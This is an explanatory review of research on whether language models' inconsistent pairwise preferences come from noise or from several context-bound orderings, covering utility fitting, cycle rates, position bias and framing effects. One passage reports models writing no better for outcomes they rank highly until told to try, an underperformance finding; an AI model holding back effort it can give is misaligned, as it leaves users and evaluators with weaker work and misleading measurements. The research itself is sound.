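# Are language models' inconsistent preferences noise or several context-bound orderings?

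## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a program trained on text to produce text. People now give these models tasks that call for judgement, such as helping with peer review, standing in for survey respondents or answering ethical questions, so researchers want to know what a model tends to favour. They usually have it choose between two items, and repeat this over many pairs. Most of the answers fit a single ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of states of the world and looked for triples (sets of three items) that were cyclic, meaning that the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin flip.

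Some cycles still remain, and they can be pronounced. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B, a model from OpenAI, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. To be consistent, it should then have sacrificed the athlete rather than the old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the woman.

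The simplest explanation is noise. On this view, the language model has one ranking, but its answers include random error, which occasionally produces a cycle among items that are close together in the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues make this assumption. Their statistical model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, gives each item a single average score and treats the remaining inconsistency as random.

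Chawla and colleagues propose instead that the answers come from several rankings, each internally consistent, and that each answer follows one of them at random. They think the rankings likely come from training, because the training texts were written by millions of people with incompatible values, and the annotators whose feedback shapes the finished model may also judge by different values.

Rankings are context-bound if something in the prompt, rather than chance, determines which one applies. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by embedding the same choices in different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post.

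A model's answers might also not come from any set of rankings. Its choices might depend on age when one of the two people is old, on occupation when both work, and so on, so that the basis of comparison changes from pair to pair. The answers would then have structure and repeat reliably, but a list of rankings would be the wrong way to describe them.

All of these are claims about patterns in answers. Chawla and colleagues stress that they use "preference" to mean only that the choices look *as if* an ordering had produced them. The word does not imply that the network stores a ranking or that the model wants anything.

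### Orderings, utilities and choice probabilities

An ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. A ranking is *complete* if, for every pair of items, it places one above the other or ranks them level. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C but cannot compare A with C has incomplete preferences. A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C. If C ranks above A instead, the three form a cycle.

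In their review of research on human and animal choice, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* that forced choices hide any lack of completeness. A respondent who must pick one of two items will do so even when indifferent. So a model that picks A over B about half the time may have no preference between them, rather than two preferences that conflict.

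A *utility function* assigns a number to each item so that higher-ranked items get higher numbers. For the ordering ABC (best to worst), the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only their order matters. Every ordering of a finite set of items has a utility function, but a cycle doesn't, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

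A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers measure how often it gives each answer. The *choice probability* p(A,B) is the share of repeated queries in which the model picks A over B. If it picks A in 16 queries out of 20, p(A,B) is 0.8 and p(B,A) is 0.2. Transitivity must therefore be defined in terms of choice probabilities, and two such definitions are in common use.

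*Weak stochastic transitivity* holds if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. With p(A,B) at 0.8 and p(B,C) at 0.7, the condition allows a p(A,C) of 0.55 and forbids one of 0.45. *Strong stochastic transitivity* asks for more. Under the same conditions A must beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates:

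p(A,C) ≥ max( p(A,B), p(B,C) ).

In the example p(A,C) must now reach 0.8.

One ordering with independent noise on each item's score satisfies the weak condition, provided that upward and downward errors of the same size are equally likely. The strong condition is guaranteed only if the noise also has the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues write that all models of this family, including Thurstone's, satisfy it. That is true for the identical noise they assume, but Mazeika and colleagues fit a version in which the spread can differ between items. Suppose A's score stays close to 2 and B's close to 1, while C's averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Then A beats B almost always, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C only 75% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity fails here even though there is a single ordering, ABC. A failure of the strong condition therefore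 rules out a single ordering only under a further assumption about the noise.

### How consistent orderings add up to a cycle

If the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB each determine a third of the choices, A beats B two thirds of the time, because ABC and CAB both rank A above B. B beats C equally often, because of ABC and BCA, and so does C over A, because of BCA and CAB. The totals form a cycle even though each ordering is transitive.

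The Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785 as a paradox of majority voting, and Chawla and colleagues trace the observation back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) applied the point to individuals. He argued that we should expect circular preferences in people who judge by many criteria, and that utility theory therefore fails, even as an approximation, in many economic situations.

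Regenwetter and colleagues give an example in which a consistent rule produces the same arithmetic. A student named Jim meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. She looks irrational until she explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has been teaching, and that she teaches next to a different one on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Jim can predict every choice once he knows her timetable, but until then his records look like random draws from three orderings. A random mixture of orderings can therefore give exactly the same rates as a set of context-bound orderings. An observer can tell them apart only by knowing what determines which ordering applies,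 which is the timetable in this example and would be some feature of the prompt for a language model.

Some patterns of choices can't be explained this way. Suppose another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of orderings yields these rates, even though they look more orderly than the first adviser's and pass the weak condition. Any ordering that puts C over A must also put B over A or C over B. Orderings that put B over A have 10% of the weight, and so do orderings that put C over B. A mixture would therefore pick C over A at most 20% of the time, but this adviser does so 30% of the time.

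May's multiple criteria can also produce choices that a mixture cannot. A chooser who consults all three of Condorcet's orderings on every occasion and takes whichever item ranks higher in two of them will always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A mixture cannot produce a cycle that regular, because each choice follows only one ordering. So "the model contains several orderings" can mean that one of them settles each answer or that all of them contribute to each answer, and the two readings predict different choice rates.

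The table compares these cases. In the equal-noise row, the rate for A over C comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's.

| Source of the choices | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Weak condition | Strong condition | Could be a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering, equal noise | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | holds | holds | yes |
| One ordering, C much noisier | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 | holds | fails | yes |
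| Condorcet's three orderings, one per choice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | yes |
| The second adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | holds | fails | no |
| Condorcet's three orderings, majority in every choice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | fails | fails | no |

The first two rows count as possible mixtures because each time noise disturbs the scores, the disturbed scores still put the items in some order. A noisy single ordering is therefore a mixture of that ordering and many scrambled copies of it. Chawla and colleagues have to claim something more specific, that the alternative orderings are few and differ systematically, with the scores of many items shifting together when one ordering replaces another.

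### When "several orderings" is an empty claim

If an analyst may decide pair by pair which ordering applies, two orderings can explain any set of choices, so the explanation has no content. Any ordering and its reverse are enough, because they disagree about every pair and one of them must match whatever the model picked. In GPT-OSS 20B's cycle, the ordering athlete, executive, old woman matches two of the choices, and its reverse matches the third. Similarly, an ordering of 50 items and its reverse can account for every possible set of answers to the 1,225 pairs, including answers chosen by coin flip.

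Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, addressed this problem in economics by counting the orderings needed to explain a person's choices. The person picks one item from every possible menu, and a different ordering, or rationale, can apply to each menu. Some collection of rationales always works, since each menu can have its own, so they look for the smallest number that explains all the choices. If that number is one, the person is rational in the ordinary economic sense. The larger it is, the less the explanation means. In one of their examples, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when the menu also has frog's legs. Two rationales explain this, one for menus with frog's legs (perhaps a sign of a good kitchen) and one for menus without.

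In their setting, a low count is informative, because a choice function over N items never needs more than N − 1 rationales and the share that needs fewer shrinks to zero as N grows. For pairwise choices, the count shows only whether the choices are transitive. By the argument from the reversed ordering, they need one rationale if they are transitive and two if they are not, however chaotic they are. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* gives a related result for choosers who combine several utility functions in each decision. Under an added assumption about how they combine them, five "reasons" per "mistake" are generically enough, so there too, adding rationales makes it possible to explain a great deal.

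Counting orderings can also make a simple rule look complicated. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a very simple rule, yet the method needs six orderings to explain their choices when there are 50 slices. The diner's two rationales are persuasive partly because there are only two and partly because it is easy to say when each applies. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude for this reason and ask for more structured forms of it.

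One of the two ways to supply the structure for language models is to fix the weights, so that each ordering settles the same share of choices on every pair. This blocks the trick with the reversed ordering. If ABC settles 70% of choices on every pair and CBA the other 30%, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each at 70%, so there is no cycle. As long as every choice follows its ordering without slips, a majority cycle like Condorcet's needs at least three orderings with fixed weights. With only two, the heavier one decides every majority, and if they weigh the same, each pair ends in a tie or in agreement. Fixed weights also commit the analyst in advance, because the weights and orderings that fit some pairs imply rates for pairs the model has not yet answered.

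The other way is to tie each ordering to a context that an observer can record without looking at the answers, such as the task in the prompt. An ordering fitted to some of the choices a model makes while writing news articles must then predict its other choices while writing news articles. This is the stricter option, since Jim with the timetable can predict where his adviser will meet him next Monday, whereas a random mixture predicts only how often she goes to each place. The analyst must name the context beforehand, because one who tries dozens of features of the prompt and keeps whichever sorts the answers best regains much of the freedom that made the claim empty.

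### What depends on the answer

Developers and outside auditors measure a model's values in one setting and would like to draw conclusions about others, which is safe only if the same ordering governs both. If the inconsistency is noise, more queries will average it away and the audit will carry over. If each context has its own ordering, repeating the audit in one context will only measure that context's ordering more precisely. Trhlik and colleagues conclude from 1.2 million choices by five models that safety guarantees obtained under one framing give limited assurance under another. There was a theoretical reason to expect this. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, summarizes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's view that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form when a reward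 strengthens the thoughts that led up to it. The overview *Shard Theory* extends the idea to artificial systems trained by reinforcement, which means rewarding some of their outputs. If it is right, a new context will often activate different values, and an audit will often fail to transfer. But the prediction is loose, because an influence on decisions need not amount to a complete ordering. Several shards might also act on the same choice, in which case the pattern could look more like May's numerous criteria than like a separate ordering for each context.

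## Eliciting choices and fitting one utility function

Most of the evidence that a language model's choices follow a single ordering comes from one procedure. Mazeika and colleagues, based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, published it in February 2025, and others have since reused it with small changes.

### Collecting the choices

The 500 outcomes include "You receive a kayak", a devastating asteroid impact, a rise in US interest rates, a job as a fry cook and the grant of Japanese citizenship to some AIs. The prompt presents two outcomes as Option A and Option B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tells the model to reply with one letter. The answer has no consequences, so the procedure measures stated preferences. Of the 23 models that answered, 18 have open weights and five are proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

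The prompt doesn't specify the current state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues mention this as a limitation when comparing models, because a model that assumes cancer is already cured may place little value on news of a cure. The same problem could affect a single model. If its background assumptions change from one occasion to the next, its answers will vary even if its values stay the same.

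The researchers ask the model each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order. They set the sampling temperature to 1, so the model draws each answer with the probability it has computed for it, and repeated queries can give different answers. They estimate the pair's choice probability from the 20 answers.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so querying each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million queries per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead query 8,965 adaptively chosen pairs, or 7% of the total. They start with random pairs in which each outcome appears twice and fit provisional scores. Then they add pairs in batches of 500 and refit after each batch. They favour pairs whose provisional scores are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far, because a comparison adds little information if the scores already predict its result. They test the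 final fit on held-out pairs drawn at random.

### Thurstone's model

Thurstone's model treats the score of an outcome as something that fluctuates. Whenever a question comes up, each of the two outcomes receives a score at random from its own normal distribution (a bell curve), and the outcome with the higher score wins. The curve for outcome x has a mean μ(x), which fixes its place in the ranking, and a variance σ²(x), which measures how widely its scores scatter. The two draws are independent of each other. The probability that x beats y is then

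p(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

Suppose, using invented values, that a kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while a gift of $10 has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means are 0.8 apart and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the language model would choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.8) = 0.79, or about 16 times in 20. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the denominator would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.4) = 0.66. The ranking would be the same, but the answers would follow it less consistently.

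To fit the model, a program adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted rates are as close as possible to the observed ones. The fitted values have no natural zero or unit, since adding the same amount to every mean, or doubling every mean and every standard deviation, leaves all predictions unchanged. With 8,965 observed rates and only 1,000 parameters, a close fit is far from guaranteed.

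Giving each outcome its own variance makes it harder to tell noise from several orderings. Suppose a carbon tax ranks near the top in one ordering and near the bottom in another, and each ordering determines half the choices. The tax will then win about half the time against outcomes in the middle. The fit can reproduce this with a middling mean and a large variance, so a conflict between two orderings looks like noise in the score of one outcome. The fit cannot reproduce a joint shift of many scores so easily, because Thurstone's model draws every score independently. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the set-up for a different purpose and fixes every outcome's variance at 1. The denominator is then √2 for every pair, and no outcome can be noisier than another.

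### What the fits showed

Mazeika and colleagues judge the fits by three measures. *Accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the model's majority answer. *Confidence* measures decisiveness as the share of the more frequent answer, averaged over pairs. The *cycle probability* is estimated from randomly sampled triples. The table gives the values for GPT-4o and for a baseline that answers every question by coin flip. The last column shows how each measure correlates, across models, with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the researchers use as their measure of scale.

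| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Cycle probability | 33% | 2.5% | −0.79 (with its logarithm) |

The baseline for confidence is above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split ten to ten. The paper reports the cycle probabilities as logarithms. Converted to a percentage, GPT-4o's is about 2.5%, so oddly it is not one of the models with fewer than 1% cycles. The coin-flip baseline is 33%, but a plain count of cycles would give 25%, so the measure may overstate cycles somewhat.

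Models with higher MMLU scores are more decisive, have fewer cycles and fit a single utility function better. These findings are not independent. If the noise shrinks while the ordering stays the same, a model becomes more confident, chooses the higher-ranked option in close pairs more often and stops producing cycles. The same changes would occur if a model followed several orderings and one of them determined a growing share of its choices, so the trend with scale is compatible with both explanations.

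The fitted utilities also predict some answers to other kinds of question. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, with ordinary outcomes. In models with higher MMLU scores, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. They also asked open questions without A and B options, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of cases, though a large minority of answers departed from the ranking.

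The paper's other evidence comes from the networks' internal activations. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these activations, with weights trained to predict some quantity. Mazeika and colleagues ran each outcome through a model on its own, recorded the activations and trained probes to predict the outcome's mean and variance. They then checked how well the probes' predictions accounted for the model's choices. Accuracy was near chance for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, but approached that of the directly fitted utilities as models got larger.

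The probe predicts from the activations for one outcome at a time, so its success means that those activations contain information about how the outcome will fare in comparisons, regardless of the alternative. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the basis of comparison changes completely from pair to pair. But it doesn't distinguish one ordering from several, because the probe's target is an average score, and a probe could predict an average over several orderings just as easily. It also doesn't show that the network uses this information when it chooses. To show that, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the choices change too.

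### The same method on newer models

The 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. He and a panel of education experts drew up 48 principles for AI in teaching, and he wrote three scenarios for each: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that violates it. He then gave the model all 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios in German, ten times each.

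Of 10,000 randomly sampled triples, 22 (0.22%) were cyclic. The fitted utilities agreed with the model's answers on 9,554 pairs, an accuracy of 92.79%. This figure is not comparable to GPT-4o's 92.0%, because Autenrieth scored the fit on the same pairs he had used to estimate it. The accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. The model split its answers five to five on 1,018 pairs, so there was no majority to predict. Only 742 pairs counted as wrong, so some ties must have counted as successes.

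Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did use held-out pairs in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted rankings for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Accuracy on the held-out pairs ranged from 88.9% to 100% over the 28 fits, with a mean of 94.4%. Even Qwen3.5 9B, a comparatively small model, averaged 93.6%, against 95.6% for the best of the seven. But these choices may have been easier than those among the 500 mixed outcomes. Each ranking covers a single domain, and in three of the four the outcomes are numbers of lives saved, so a general preference for saving more lives would determine many of the choices.

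The same study found that a utility function can fit a model's choices closely without predicting how well the model performs when a preferred outcome is at stake. The researchers had the models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking beat texts written for one near the bottom only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly asking the models to make an effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, so they were able to write better texts.

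*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also finds that coherence and strength of preference rise with capability, using a wider range of models and choices between real-world tasks instead of the original set of outcomes. But it cites work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who compared stated with revealed preferences and found only moderate internal coherence. Some of the consistency may therefore be specific to bare A-or-B questions and not extend to the model's choices in general.

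### How to read cycle rates

If a model chose at random between each pair of three options, its three choices could come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so by chance 25% of triples would be cyclic and 75% transitive. GPT-5.1's 99.78% transitivity is therefore less impressive than it looks, but still far above chance.

The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a cycle rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cyclic triples if every pair were compared. A single reversed pair can account for many of these, because in an otherwise perfect ranking it creates one cycle for every outcome ranked between the two. A reversed pair 100 places apart creates 99 cycles, so roughly 2,100 such reversals, fewer than 2% of all pairs, would be enough to reach 1%. A reversed pair of neighbours creates none, so the cycle rate mainly measures large reversals.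 It also doesn't show whether the cycles are scattered evenly, as noise would tend to scatter them, or concentrated in certain topics, which would suggest structure.

How low the rate falls depends heavily on the choice of items. Any model that understands the question will pick a kayak over an asteroid impact, and a random triple from such a mixed set will often contain an outcome that is plainly better or worse than the other two. That alone makes a cycle unlikely. Suppose that, given Autenrieth's scenarios, a chooser always takes a scenario that follows its principle over a neutral one, and a neutral one over one that violates it, but flips a coin between two scenarios of the same kind. Cycles can then arise only when all three scenarios are of the same kind, which is the case for 10.6% of triples, and a quarter of those will be cyclic. The chooser would score 97.3% transitivity with no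 ranking within the three groups. GPT-5.1 scores higher, so its answers contain finer distinctions too, but the ability to tell good teaching from bad is enough to explain most of the gap between 75% and 99.78%.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* avoids easy triples by sampling only outcomes that are consecutive in the fitted ranking. But these neighbours have nearly equal scores, so even a chooser with a single noisy ordering will choose between them almost at random and produce many cycles. A cycle rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate that one noisy ordering would produce on the same pairs. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, compares the observed cycles with a coin-flip baseline and with choices simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, using the same pairs and the same number of comparisons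 for each. A cycle rate above the Bradley-Terry one would suggest that something other than independent noise is contributing.

### How to read accuracy

Accuracy has a similar problem with easy pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utilities mostly on close pairs but test them on random pairs, whose outcomes are often far apart. This is a reasonable test of whether the ranking holds across the whole set, but a weak test of how well the utilities fit the close pairs, where most of the inconsistency is.

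Scoring the predictions as right or wrong also discards information. If the fitted probability of a choice is 0.55 and the model makes that choice 95% of the time, the prediction counts as correct despite being off by 40 points. If the fitted probability is 0.51 and the observed rate is 45%, the prediction counts as an error despite being off by only 6. A hidden second ordering would be detectable mainly because it shifts choice rates away from what independent noise predicts, and this measure misses any shift that doesn't change which outcome the model picks most often.

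An accuracy below 100% also does not show that a single ordering is wrong. If a model's true rate of choosing one outcome over another is 55%, a sample of 20 answers will show a majority for the other outcome about a quarter of the time, and even the true ordering would mispredict those pairs. GPT-4o's 8% of misses could be mostly such close calls, or they could include real departures from the ranking.

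Averaging over the two orders of presentation also removes some of the inconsistency before the fit. A model that replies "A" to all 20 queries gives each outcome ten votes, so its choice probability is 0.5, the same as for a model that guesses. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant "A" as expressing indifference, but others dispute this. Whatever the explanation, the order of the options is a recordable feature of the prompt, and averaging over it discards one of the simplest forms of dependence on context.

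### What a good fit leaves open

A ranking estimated from 7% of the pairs predicts the majority choice in 92% of other pairs, which would not happen if answers were random or followed a separate rule for every pair. For the bare A-or-B question, one ordering accounts for most of the larger models' choices.

High accuracy does not rule out a second ordering. Suppose one ordering determined 80% of the choices on every pair and another determined the remaining 20%. With enough queries, the majority choice on every pair would match the first ordering. A single utility function could then predict the majority choices with 100% accuracy, even though a fifth of the answers followed the second ordering.

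The confidence figures limit how many choices a second ordering could determine. On average, GPT-4o gave the less frequent answer to a question 9.7% of the time. Two unrelated orderings disagree about half of all pairs, so even if all these minority answers came from a second, unrelated ordering, it would determine only about 19% of choices. If the two orderings disagreed about only a quarter of pairs, the share could be as high as 39%. Random error and a tendency to pick one letter also produce some of the minority answers, so the real share would be smaller, but neither the accuracy nor the cycle rate shows how much each contributes.

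These limits also hold only for the prompt that produced the answers, since another context may have its own ordering. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the wording, language and labels changed, but those checks did not vary the model's role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) prompted one model with different personas and fitted a separate Thurstone ranking for each. The correlations between these rankings were mostly weak and never exceeded 0.51. Fitting each context separately can thus reveal differences that a single fit does not test for.

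Within one context, the only evidence is how often the model chooses each option. If the model has a single ordering with independent noise, its minority answers should occur mostly in pairs with similar utilities and for outcomes with a large variance. Its answers should also violate transitivity no more often than choices simulated from the same fit. Chawla and colleagues run a simulation of this kind, but we can't conclude much from its result until we know how much a model's answers vary when nothing of substance in the question has changed.

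## Measuring how much of the inconsistency is noise

The *noise floor* is the inconsistency that remains when a question's meaning stays the same. Researchers can repeat a question word for word, swap the order of its options, relabel them or paraphrase the whole prompt, and each of these alters some answers. Reframing is a borderline case because it keeps the facts but shifts the emphasis, which may give the model a reason to choose differently. Variation can count as evidence of context-bound orderings only if it exceeds the noise floor. The floor is not entirely random, though, because a tendency such as favouring the first option is predictable.

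### Repeating the same question

When a model answers the same prompt in different ways, the usual cause is sampling, the random draw that selects each answer. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the prompt. Suppose they ask a model to choose between a kayak and $10, and score the kayak as 1 and the money as 0. If the model picks the kayak with probability p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half.

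The amount of variation also depends on the temperature, which the researchers choose. The software divides the log-odds of the answers by the temperature before drawing one, so a model that picks the kayak 60% of the time at temperature 1 will pick it 98% of the time at temperature 0.1. A low temperature makes a weak preference look strong, but it doesn't change which option the model favours. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted mean utilities correlated above 0.99 across settings. For GPT-4o, the number of answers per question mattered more than the temperature.

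Repeating the same prompt does not show whether the variation in answers is error, because a mixture of orderings like the one Chawla and colleagues propose would also make the answers vary.

### Splitting the variance of one choice

When researchers ask the same question in several wordings, they can split the variance of the answers into variance within each wording and variance between wordings. The table does this for the kayak and the $10, using invented rates for four wordings.

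| Wording | Share of kayak answers | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from the mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.035 |

The pooled answers have a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, which equals the sum of the last two means. So 83% of the variance is within wordings and 17% is between them. An analyst who looked only at the pooled answers would see a 70% preference for the kayak and miss that the fourth wording reverses the majority.

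With real data, chance inflates the between-wording part of the variance, so a test for wording effects must allow for it. If each wording gets 20 answers, sampling alone adds about 0.175/20, or 0.009, to the variance of the observed shares. With two answers per wording, it adds 0.0875, more than twice the true between-wording variance of 0.035.

Even a real difference between wordings might be specific to this one pair of items. If the fourth wording triggers a different ordering, it should also change choices between other items, and those changed choices should fit a consistent ranking of their own.

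### Position and labels

Researchers measure the effect of position by asking each question in both orders. If a model picks the kayak 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average of 70% estimates its preference, and the 20-point deviation on either side is due to position. Labels need a separate test because Option A comes first in the usual prompt, which makes a habit of answering "A" look the same as a habit of picking the first option. Researchers can separate the two by printing Option B first or by using labels with no natural order.

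Position effects persist in newer models. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of first names, numbers and fictional cities. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, picked the name listed first in 82% of comparisons. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose by content would pick the name listed first exactly half the time. Haiku must therefore have picked the name listed first in both orders for at least 64% of pairs, and content can have determined the choice in at most 36%.

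Soon after *Utility Engineering* appeared, critics pointed out that in several cases the order of the options affected the answer more than the model's supposed preferences did. They concluded that these preferences were weak at best and that the method might not be measuring preferences at all.

Mazeika and colleagues responded in an appendix that a model expresses indifference by giving the same letter whichever option is listed first. GPT-4o tends to answer "A" in such cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It consistently picks the car when the sum is $1,000 and the money when it is $10,000, but at $3,000 it answers "A" in both orders. So GPT-4o defaults to a letter only when the options are close in value. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, across many models, utilities predict held-out choices markedly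 better if the fit averages over both orders.

Neither result settles the matter. Suppose a model has a definite preference in every pair, but its training also gives it a constant bias towards answering "A". The bias will decide all the close pairs, including the $3,000 one, and averaging over both orders will improve the fit because the bias cancels out. GPT-4o might then prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" in both orders, in which case recording the pair as a tie would be a mistake.

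Others defended the paper by arguing that option order is just another source of the variance already in Thurstone's model. This is true of data averaged over both orders, where a model that always answers "A" and one that answers at random both choose each option 50% of the time. But the variance in Thurstone's model comes from random draws, and if a model always answers "A", anyone who knows the order of the options can predict which one it will choose.

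Several kinds of data could separate indifference from a constant push:

- Researchers could fit the utilities without the order-dependent pairs and check whether the two outcomes in each of those pairs come out level. Indifference implies that they should, while a constant push allows a gap.
- They could raise the sum of money in small steps and read the probability of "A" directly from the network. A constant push predicts that this probability changes steadily with the sum. If it stays flat over a wide range, a push is unlikely, but so is indifference in the ordinary sense, because $3,000 and $4,000 can't both be worth exactly as much as the car.
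- They could offer "no preference" as a third answer and see whether the model gives it for the same pairs.

Some results fit the indifference reading poorly. In the study by Blumer and colleagues, GPT-5 mini picked the first option in 51% of comparisons between names but only 39% of comparisons between cities. A placeholder answer that stayed the same across topics would not produce this difference.

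A position effect can also appear when one option is plainly better. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt mentioned no deadline, the model's preference was stable when the options swapped places. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model chose the later payment 47% to 53% of the time. Its choices followed the position of the options, while the size of the sum and the format of the labels made almost no difference. Indifference is an unlikely explanation, since the larger payment would arrive too late to be useful. The model probably failed to work out the answer and chose by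 position instead.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 30 models. Only frontier models such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose the payment that met the deadline 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A choice rate near 50% can therefore reflect confusion as well as indifference, and the same model can choose consistently on one version of a question but choose based on the position of the options on another.

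### Paraphrases, translations and irrelevant text

The next step is to change the words around the options. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after each of several changes and correlated the results. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, added typos, and asked which option the model "would select" instead of which it preferred. They also replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y. The correlations were all high, and far above the correlations with randomly generated rankings.

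In another check, they put the question after long excerpts from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks. The resulting utilities again correlated highly with the originals. For seven randomly chosen outcomes, the utilities hardly drifted as the prompt included more of the excerpts. But the excerpts had nothing to do with the choice, which was still a bare A-or-B question, so this is a weaker change than making the choice part of the task, as Trhlik and colleagues do.

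A high correlation also allows more disagreement than it seems to. If two sets of normally distributed scores correlate at 0.95, they rank about 10% of pairs in opposite orders. At 0.99, they do so for 4.5%. Most of these pairs have close scores, as do most of the pairs on which a model is inconsistent. The checks show that the broad ranking of kayaks, jobs and disasters doesn't depend on wording, but they are much weaker evidence about whether wording explains the remaining contradictory answers.

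### Framing against a paraphrase baseline

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, examined individual decisions instead of whole rankings. They assembled 24,070 two-option decisions from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Language models then rewrote them in three ways that were meant to preserve the facts:

- *Value-tinted narration* retells the scenario so that a particular value, such as security, comes to the fore.
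- A *temporal slice* describes the consequences of one option as immediate and those of the other as long-term.
- *Narrative vividness* describes one option as a concrete action in progress.

For comparison, the researchers also paraphrased the same texts by translating them into another language and back. A flip occurs when the model's majority answer, out of ten, differs from its majority answer to the original text. The table gives the average flip rates for the three main models, with the rates for paraphrases in brackets.

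| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

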